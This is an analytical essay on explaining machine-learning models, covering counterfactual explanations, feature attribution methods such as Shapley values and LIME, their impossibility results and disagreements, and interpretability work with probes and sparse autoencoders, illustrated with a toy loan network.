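The smallest change that gives a picture a different label may be too faint to see. Suppose a simplified classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1, with weights of either 0.01 or −0.01, and that lowering the score by 5 changes the label. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the direction that lowers the score is enough, since 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5, and the picture looks the same as before. Switching 500 suitable pixels between black and white can also change the label, but the difference is visible. The faint change has a Euclidean distance of about 1.6 from the original and the visible one about 22.4, so a search that minimizes this distance returns the faint change. If distance is measured by adding up the sizes of the pixel changes, both are 500 from the original.

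Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example, because an attacker could use it to fool the classifier. Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest such alteration as "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggest it fools the classifier because the new picture lies slightly outside the space of real images, and conclude that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original.

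Many methods therefore limit how many features change, keep each feature within its usual range, or prefer results close to the training data. It isn't obvious whether these constraints reflect the model or the needs of its audience. The invisible noise reveals something true about the model, because it does change the model's label. A limit on the number of changes is for readers, who can't take in 100,000 of them. Closeness to the training data has more to do with the inputs the model is likely to receive. One of Wachter and colleagues' searches returned a student whose race was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means white and 1 means Black, and a law school has no use for its network's prediction about such a student.

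A counterfactual that meets the constraints is still true of the model, but people may mistake it for the change to which the model is most sensitive. The software has discarded counterfactuals closer to the original input because they looked odd. Some of the discarded ones may matter to an engineer, since adversarial patterns can reflect features that the network uses.

The constraints don't capture how people judge explanations very well either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. It compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number of changed features, the distance from the original and the closeness to the training data. The correlations were generally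 weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With at most 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, but a measure would need a large correlation to stand in for human judgment. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd-workers in which the counterfactuals people preferred matched the nearest ones in only 63.81% of cases.

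### Whether counterfactuals help people predict a model

People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested both liking and learning with 127 participants and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit after 3 units of alcohol instead of 5. A second group saw causal statements ("because he drank 5 units"), and a control group saw only the verdict. All participants predicted the app's verdicts on 40 cases with feedback and then on 40 new ones without it.

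The counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0% (guessing would give about half). Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, at about two more correct answers in every 40. Counterfactuals had a clearer advantage over causal statements in satisfaction (27.8 against 22.8 on a summed scale) and trust (26.2 against 20.2), although neither score was significantly higher than with the verdict alone. The app used a known formula with five inputs, so it was much easier to learn than a large network.

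More recent evidence is weaker. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Each person received no explanation, a score for each feature's importance, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with ranges. In the loan case, a single counterfactual would be an income of 25,000 euros and one late payment. With ranges, any income of at least 25,000 euros would be enough, provided the man had at most one late payment and the same debt. People who saw ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than those who saw no explanation. Single counterfactuals did not significantly improve estimates (p = 0.079).

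When Röber and colleagues asked participants to predict the model's output for new houses, no kind of explanation made a significant difference. The range group nevertheless delegated more decisions to the model when they had full information about the house. Reliance can therefore increase without any measurable improvement in people's ability to predict the model. The added reliance may still have been reasonable, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves.

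*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap with a language model's explanations of its own answers, which need not be counterfactuals. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer altered versions of a question. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. It is reasonable to expect counterfactuals to help users slightly with simple systems, and to doubt that users know how small the benefit is.

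### Contest and recourse

Predicting a model is only one use for an explanation. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time, and they argue that none of these requires opening the black box. A table listing the loan network's verdicts would produce the same counterfactuals as the network, so the applicant can't learn anything about h1 and h2 from them, but he may not care. If he hears that he would have got the loan with one late payment and 5,000 euros more income, he can infer that the bank has more than one late payment on file, and he can dispute that record if he paid late only once.

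Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. In the law school test, the counterfactuals for both Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual that keeps race the same doesn't show that race had no effect.

Barocas and colleagues object that the advice rests on assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do, but our applicant can't undo a late payment and may have to wait years for it to leave his record. A person who changes jobs to raise her income also shortens her time in her current job, which can lead to a rejection if the model counts that too. The advice also assumes that the training data can determine how much of one feature is equivalent to another. One lender's data might make a year in a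 job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's $10,000, though neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. The advice ignores the rest of her life, such as the health insurance that comes with a new job. It also assumes that the model stays the same and that increasing a favourable feature always helps, although lenders regularly retrain their models, and a model might score two to four years in a job higher than five. Wachter and colleagues would handle retraining by having the law treat the counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan.

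A promise would help with recourse, but contesting a decision may require a different explanation. A search for the easiest change tends to pass over facts that nobody can change, and those may have counted most against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues warn that he could come away believing he had controlled the outcome when the decision had depended largely on his race. They also point out that the lender makes all these choices, including which interest rate to use as the foil, and could make them in ways that favor its profits.

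Offering several counterfactuals would leave more of the choice to the applicant. But each one reveals more of the model, and lenders like counterfactuals partly because they keep the model secret. A competitor could work out the loan network's whole rule from a handful of them.

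## Picking out a few causes from many

Any explanation short enough for a refusal letter leaves out most of the causes of the refusal. People also leave most causes out of ordinary explanations. If a warehouse burns down, the investigator blames a lit cigarette rather than the oxygen in the air. The fire needed both, but she picks the cigarette because it is the one that isn't normally there. If the fire had started in a laboratory chamber that was supposed to contain no oxygen, she would blame the oxygen.

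People also favour causes that somebody could have controlled, so they blame the smoker more readily than the dry weather. And they like simple explanations, a preference that can mislead them. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would explain both, and so would a combination of two unrelated diseases that each affect 1 in 50. The single disease is the simpler explanation, but the chance of having both of the others is 1 in 2,500, so the pair is four times as likely.

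The investigator can leave out the oxygen because her listener already knows about it and because the next warehouse will contain it too. Neither reason applies to a neural network. A refused applicant can't fill in what the bank's explanation left out, and the omitted contributions may be quite different for the next applicant.

The omitted causes may also outweigh the selected ones. Suppose a network adds up 1,000 contributions to a refusal score and refuses any applicant who scores above 3. For one applicant, ten contributions are 0.1 each and the other 990 are 0.005 each. The ten add up to 1 out of a total of 5.95, about 17%, and the network would still refuse the applicant without them. They look like the obvious reasons because each is twenty times as large as any of the others.

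### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. Many rely on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

To calculate Shapley values for our applicant, we compare him with a baseline applicant, say one with an income of 3, a debt of 2 and one late payment, who gets a score of 0. We replace the baseline's features with our applicant's one at a time and record how much the score changes at each step. These changes can depend on the order. If we lower income from 3 to 2 before changing the debt, the score stays at 0, because debt still doesn't exceed income. If we have already raised the debt to 3, lowering income adds 1. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, so income gets 0.5.

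In general, for n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

We can divide up either the score or the verdict, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. The table shows both divisions for two baselines that differ only in income.

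| Output | Baseline (income, debt, late payments) | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | 3, 2, 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Verdict | 2, 2, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The baseline plays the same role as the fire investigator's sense of what is normal. Compared with somebody who earns 3, our applicant's income of 2 is unusually low and is partly blamed for the result, but compared with somebody who also earns 2, it is ordinary and isn't blamed at all. The investigator and her listener probably agree about what is normal in a warehouse, whereas an engineer picked the baseline for the bank's software and the applicant has never seen it.

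Shapley values don't take into account what anybody can control or show what would reverse a decision. Late payments have the largest share against the first baseline, so a bank that named them as the main reason would be reporting the calculation correctly. But with one late payment instead of two, the applicant would have a score of 1 and the network would still refuse him, because the refusal is overdetermined. The zero for income is just as easy to misread, since raising his income from 2 to 3 would halve his score.

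LIME, another widely used method, doesn't divide up the score. It creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula g to the results. In the version that Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, use for credit decisions, the software looks for the g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the applicant, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. With a small neighbourhood and a negligible penalty, LIME would recover the formula "debt − income + late payments − 1" for our applicant.

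Income has a positive Shapley value in the first row of the table and a negative coefficient in LIME, and both are right. The Shapley value is positive because his income is lower than the baseline's, which raised his score. LIME's coefficient is negative because earning more would lower his score.

### What nobody can infer from the shares

Many people read attributions as if they showed what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. They prove that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing.

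The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So do integrated gradients, which move in a straight line from the baseline to the case and add up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. (On the loan network's score, they give the same shares as Shapley values for both baselines.)

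The problem arises even in models with one feature. Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and both give 1 at an income of 2 and 0 at the baseline income of 3. In the first model, the score falls steadily between those incomes. In the second, it rises to 1.5 at an income of 2.5 and then drops to 0. For an applicant with an income of 2, any complete method gives income a share of 1 in both models, because the shares must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score. Yet a small raise would lower the applicant's score in the first model and increase it in the second.

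Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any case, feature and local behaviour, under some assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the case, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in either way near the case and to vary as needed elsewhere. Networks built from units like those in the loan network are usually flexible enough.

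Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly sticks with "rises", and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly switches to "falls", each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and she could match that limit by tossing a coin.

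This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether attributions are more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well attributions showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

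The theorem doesn't rule out every way of learning about a model. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. A gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change a feature and look at the result, which is how the counterfactual searches in the last section work. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. A bank could easily run its own model that many times, though the number of runs grows exponentially when features have to change together.

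Giving one share to a group of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, along with a positive result for attributions to groups. In the loan network, income and debt matter only through the gap between them. If we treat them as a pair, the pair and late payments each get 1 with either baseline.

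### How far the methods disagree

Engineers often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

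Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. For images, agreement depended on whether the features were patches or pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked whole patches of a picture very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and another gradient method produced almost uncorrelated rankings of individual pixels (0.001).

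Newer comparisons are just as mixed. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same sets of explanations for 10,880 questions, and the two methods agreed on the top explanation only about a fifth of the time. But *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found high agreement among most methods when models predicted numbers from relational databases.

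Pratama and Tseng tested a combination of several models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Eight of the ten features that SHAP ranked as most important were also in LIME's top ten, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The correlation between the two methods' feature rankings was 0.43, which was not statistically significant.

They also report that income's share was about as likely to be positive as negative from one applicant to the next, and they treat this as instability. I don't think it has to be, because shares measured against a typical applicant should be positive for people who earn less than that applicant and negative for people who earn more. A sensible model could therefore produce roughly even numbers of each.

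*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a more general version of this point.

That 2026 paper argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, the same kind of altered inputs and the same definition of what they are measuring. Popular comparisons often don't meet these conditions. The table above shows how much can change within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, likewise warns that the choice of baseline can strongly affect an explanation.

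Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods answer different questions. This doesn't help an applicant, whose letter will list "main reasons" without specifying which question they answer. Agreement between methods also proves little, since Shapley values and integrated gradients both give his income a share of zero against the second baseline.

Turning the numbers into prose can add further errors. Pratama and Tseng averaged the SHAP and LIME results and gave the top four features to a small language model, which wrote a rationale for the decision. In a case they audited, the rationale described three of the four features as raising the applicant's risk, although they lowered it according to the attributions.

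### Cutting down a language model

Researchers also select a few causes from many when they explain what happens inside a language model. An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a particular token, with links showing how strongly each feature influenced the next. A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune the features and links with the least influence on the output.

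A pruned graph can keep most of the influence and still miss what decided the answer. Suppose that, in the sentence the model should continue with "Juana" rather than "Kristi", "Juana" scores 10 and "Kristi" 9.5, and the graph for "Juana" keeps 80% of the contributions to its score. The missing 20% is 2 points, four times the lead. If the discarded contributions raised both names equally, leaving them out doesn't affect the explanation of why the model chose "Juana" over "Kristi". If they raised only "Juana", they decided the answer. The graph retains the same percentage in both cases, but a researcher can tell them apart by ablating the discarded parts and checking whether the answer changes.

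### Whether explanations have to be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks a better method would not fix the problem with explaining black boxes. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can interpret from the start.

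Her argument works well against simplified copies of a whole model, which researchers call surrogates. The loan network's two-part rule gives the right verdict for every applicant, so the bank could use the rule instead of the network. If a surrogate can't replace the network, it must get some applicants wrong.

It works less well against explanations of a single decision, which can be incomplete without being false. Networks like ours divide their possible inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a linear formula. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* presents a method that finds the region containing a given input and lists the region's boundaries, leaving out redundant ones. For our applicant, the boundaries give two conditions, that his debt exceeds his income and that he has more than one late payment. Everyone who meets both conditions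 is refused, so the explanation is exactly true.

The explanation is still easy to misunderstand, because it sounds as if both conditions were necessary, when two late payments alone would have been enough. An applicant with two late payments and no debt falls into a neighbouring region, which has its own explanation. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions, and although many of them are empty, listing them all is generally infeasible even for small networks, according to the paper. An engineer can therefore get a true statement about one applicant without learning how the network handles other applicants.

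Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defends surrogates even though they are false. Scientists use false models all the time. A subway map gets the distances between stations wrong, which makes it easier to use. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge with Newtonian physics relies on a theory that is strictly false, but we would still say she can understand the collapse. Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, because they depart from the truth only where it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand.

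The comparison between surrogate models and Newton's laws is a good one, but it sets a high standard. Physicists know that Newton's laws fail at speeds close to that of light, so engineers can trust them for bridges, where speeds are far lower. Páez accepts that users of a surrogate similarly need to know where it is reliable.

Testing a surrogate on familiar cases won't establish this. Suppose every past customer with two or more late payments also had debts that exceeded their income by more than 5,000 euros. A surrogate that predicts refusal for anyone whose debts exceed their income by more than 5,000 euros would then match the loan network on every customer in the bank's records. The bank then starts advertising to wealthier people, and the woman from our earlier examples, with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, applies after paying late twice. The surrogate predicts that she will get the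 loan, but the network refuses her.

The bank could have discovered this in advance, because an engineer can invent an applicant and run the network on her, without having to wait for an extreme case to occur as a physicist does. Anyone who claims that a surrogate is true enough should therefore test it on cases unlike those used to build it, chosen to make it fail. No set of tests will cover every case for a network with thousands of inputs, and *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* argues that simplified copies can't guarantee the safety of the original.

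Sometimes the bank doesn't need a surrogate. One example in Páez's later defence is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which performed about as well as a less readable type of model trained on the same data. But the rules were themselves a prediction model that doctors could use directly, so the example supports Rudin at least as much as it supports Páez.

Short lists of rules are harder to write for images. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that most attribution methods assign each feature a share of the prediction that the model may never have used, and propose building networks that do use such shares. These networks calculate a coefficient for each feature of an image, multiply each feature by its coefficient and add up the results to make the prediction. The shares are then part of the computation, but they don't necessarily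 make sense to people. One version classified simple shapes accurately, but its coefficients were little better than chance at picking out the shapes in the picture. Versions with a different internal design did much better. However, a neural network still calculates the coefficients, and explaining why it produces those values is as hard as before.

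## Whether a network's internal features match human concepts

Unlike income and debt, the hidden units h1 and h2 had no existing names. We could describe h1 as the amount by which debt exceeds income because its formula fits on one line. In a large network, a unit's formula involves thousands of other units, so researchers name the unit after what activates it. The name almost always comes from existing human vocabulary, and it may not fit the unit.

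### How internal features get human names

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for what that pattern stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the two apart, as philosophers do when they distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. In the loan network, h1 is a vehicle, and its content, if it has any, is that the applicant owes more than he earns.

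Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. h1 meets all three. It is above zero exactly when debt exceeds income. Ablating it would make the network approve a loan for an applicant rejected only because of his debts. When the researcher copied the man's h1 into the woman's run, the network treated her as over-indebted although she wasn't.

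Most methods for naming a network's features give only partial evidence that the names fit. The simplest is to run thousands of inputs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a unit, and look at the top few. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier. A researcher collects the network's activations on sentences already marked as positive or negative, then trains the probe to predict those marks from the activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about sentiment, but the network may not use that information.

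Single neurons are hard to name because many respond to several unrelated things. According to a popular hypothesis called superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. It approximates the layer's activations x as

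x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where each d is a direction and each z is the strength of that feature on this input. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features are at zero on any given input.

Suppose a layer of two neurons has three feature directions: (1, 0) for debt, (0, 1) for late payments and (0.6, 0.8) for applying at night. If the activations are (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly as a night application of strength 1, or as debt of strength 0.6 plus late payments of strength 0.8. The penalty is λ for the first reconstruction and 1.4λ for the second, so it favours the night application. If the applicant in fact applied in the morning and had some debt and some late payments, that description is wrong. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist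 that using the method means accepting a theory, namely that features are directions and that few are active at once.

The researcher also decides how many features there will be. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which some settings yield a few broad features and others yield many narrow ones, with no principled way to choose between them. They don't think this has to be a defect, since biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. They would judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it weakens any claim that networks share our concepts, because researchers who choose how broad the features are may settle on the ones that look familiar.

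One autoencoder can have more than 70,000 features, so researchers usually have a language model name them. The model reads the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a label. To score the label, researchers give a language model the label and a set of passages with certain words marked. The feature was active on the marked words in only some of the passages, and the model has to identify which. The usual score is the probability that the model ranks a correct marking above an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing.

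### When a fitting label misleads

Suppose the ten applicants with the highest h1 all own restaurants, since opening a restaurant takes a large loan. Someone who sees only those ten might label the unit "restaurant owner", but h1 is also active for a student with a small debt and no income. Sampling applicants from the whole range of activations, including some at zero, would show that the label is too narrow.

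In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite several studies in which explanations of a network looked plausible at first but later proved incomplete or made up. Automatic labelling can produce many such explanations. For example, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show a feature that was labelled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The feature was active on the letters "Stark", and its strongest examples mentioned the Starkville symphony orchestra, a firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark.

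A subtler error is to misname a unit that responds to something missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept, for a given input, if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation. By this definition, h1 encodes the absence of income. With a debt of 10, h1 is 8 when income is 2 and 0 when income is 12. The applicants at the top of the list would all have large debts, so a reader could easily name the unit "large debt" and wrongly expect it to respond just as strongly to borrowers with large debts and high incomes.

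A unit's top examples don't show what suppresses it, because they contain as little of that as possible. Feature attribution has a similar limitation, since it divides the credit for a prediction among the things in the picture. If a classifier calls a dog an Irish setter partly because it has no spaniel's snout, the picture has no spaniel-snout pixels to credit. Hesse and colleagues therefore look at the inputs that lower a unit's activation most as well as those that raise it most. They also compute attributions for "Irish setter" on pictures of other breeds, where a spaniel's snout can have a negative attribution.

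They tested the idea on three image classifiers. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again.

| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
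| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered average activation by a tenth, and a patch chosen as least activating lowered it by two thirds. Some drop was expected, since the patches were selected for low activation, but they also suppressed the unit in pictures that otherwise activated it strongly. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues repeatedly found individual units that were active for one dog breed, such as the border collie, and suppressed by features of a similar breed, such as the Leonberger.

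People use absence as evidence, as when a doctor considers the symptoms a patient doesn't have. The network does too, but the usual methods for naming its features miss this.

Engineers can fail to fix a network if they overlook what it has learned from a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. The standard repair penalises the network for relying on the patch when it predicts "benign". After that repair, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the researchers put patches next to them, because it had also learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Penalising that as well raised the figure to 43%. The same network recognised 88% of malignant lesions in pictures without patches, so the second repair substantially reduced its dependence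 on patches but did not end it.

### The same methods on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually assume that a feature they can name is something the network learned. They can test this by running the method that found it on a network with random weights. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier, and found that the maps could still look plausible after they randomised the weights.

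*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis involved many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

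The paper proposes a test that works for probes and for other methods. The researcher randomises the network B times, applies the method to each random copy, and counts how many copies score at least as well as the trained network. Then

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 20 copies, p can still fall below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained network.

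With 100 random copies, the test gave these results for three well-known kinds of probe:

- Probes for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, an early language model. At no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random copies.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random copies only in BERT's middle layers.
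- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places did better on the last layers of a small language model, Pythia-160m, than on copies with random layers. But they already explained about 45% of the variation in location from the vectors the model assigns to words before its first layer.

A network with random weights still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The paper therefore warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test contain no grammar. The test measures how much the trained layers add to the information already in the words.

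Heap and colleagues ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. At each size, they compared the trained model with the same model before training and with two randomised versions, one of which kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every word, so a repeated word got different noise each time. They trained autoencoders on all of these, had a language model label 100 features from each, and scored the labels.

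In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. A language model could apparently name the features of the randomised version about as well as those of the trained one.

One likely reason is that language is sparse, since any passage uses only a small fraction of the available words. A random layer can preserve that structure. If x is a sum of a few directions, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), which is also a sum of a few directions with the same coefficients. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

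Several findings support autoencoders. Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random versions of their smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer networks had also found that label scores differed between the two. Another earlier study, using chess games as data, found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that even where average scores were alike, the features differed in the way that matters most when searching for concepts. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some did so while still fitting their labels well.

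In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version they fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the weights that decide when a feature is active. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one near its random starting point. Across their comparisons, these versions scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through its features.

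A direction kept "near its starting point" can still change substantially. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting value. A direction that meets this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in a layer of the size they used, with 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The looser autoencoder therefore had plenty of room to learn, and it was the one that matched full training on labels. The fixed versions are stronger evidence, although half of each autoencoder could still adapt.

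Their other experiment is harder to dispute, because they knew the right features in advance. They generated artificial activations using 3,200 features, each a direction in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When some features were common and others rare, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The fourth type recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common, so the method can work under favourable conditions. But a researcher who sees only how much variation an autoencoder explains can't tell whether it has found the network's features or a different set that adds up to nearly the same activations.

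### A foreign method that people can follow

Researchers can give a network's feature a human name that doesn't fit it. They have also found a network using a method that no person would choose but that people can fully understand. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small network trained to add modulo 113 did so with sines and cosines.

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again from 0 after 112. A person adds 70 and 60, gets 130, and subtracts 113 to get 17. The trigonometric method turns each number n into an angle of 360° × n / 113. That makes 70 an angle of 223.0° and 60 an angle of 191.2°. It then combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

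cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Here the cosine is (−0.731)(−0.981) − (−0.682)(−0.193) = 0.586, and the matching formula for the sine gives 0.811. The angle with that cosine and sine is 54.2°, which represents 17. No separate step is needed to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

To choose an answer, the method scores each candidate by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 54.2°. The score for 17 is 1, and the score for 18 is 0.998. To widen this small gap, the method repeats the calculation with every angle multiplied by some whole number and adds up the scores. With a multiplier of 40, 17 still scores 1 but 18 scores −0.61, which brings their totals to 2 and 0.39. The next-highest totals are then 1.91, for 14 and 20, and further rounds can separate them from 17 too.

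The network adds using trigonometry, without any steps like the carrying or subtracting that children learn. Anyone who knows some trigonometry can prove that the method is right, so the network's concepts are human ones, though not ones people would expect to find in addition.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found, also in 2023, that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. One alternative is to take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, whose direction here is 207.1°, and double that angle to get 414.2°, which is 54.2° again. This works badly when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other, because the halfway point is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Testing such pairs could help tell the two methods apart, although both give the right answer on other pairs.

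Researchers can also disagree about how a small model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same model on another algorithmic task. Each team's explanation seemed valid, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent.

### Concepts that may stay out of reach

Mathematicians had worked out trigonometry centuries before anyone found it in a network, but networks may also use concepts that nobody has worked out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H for those its human interpreter understands. If C_M lies inside C_H, the interpreter needs no new concepts. Otherwise, C_M \ C_H contains the concepts the interpreter lacks. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation. The rest are "alien concepts", C_A, which affect what the machine does but which nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

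For somebody who never studied trigonometry, the cosine belongs to C_M \ C_H (concepts the model has and she lacks) but not to C_A (alien concepts), because she could take a course. Whether a concept is alien therefore depends on whether people could learn it, so failing to recognise a feature today doesn't show that it is alien.

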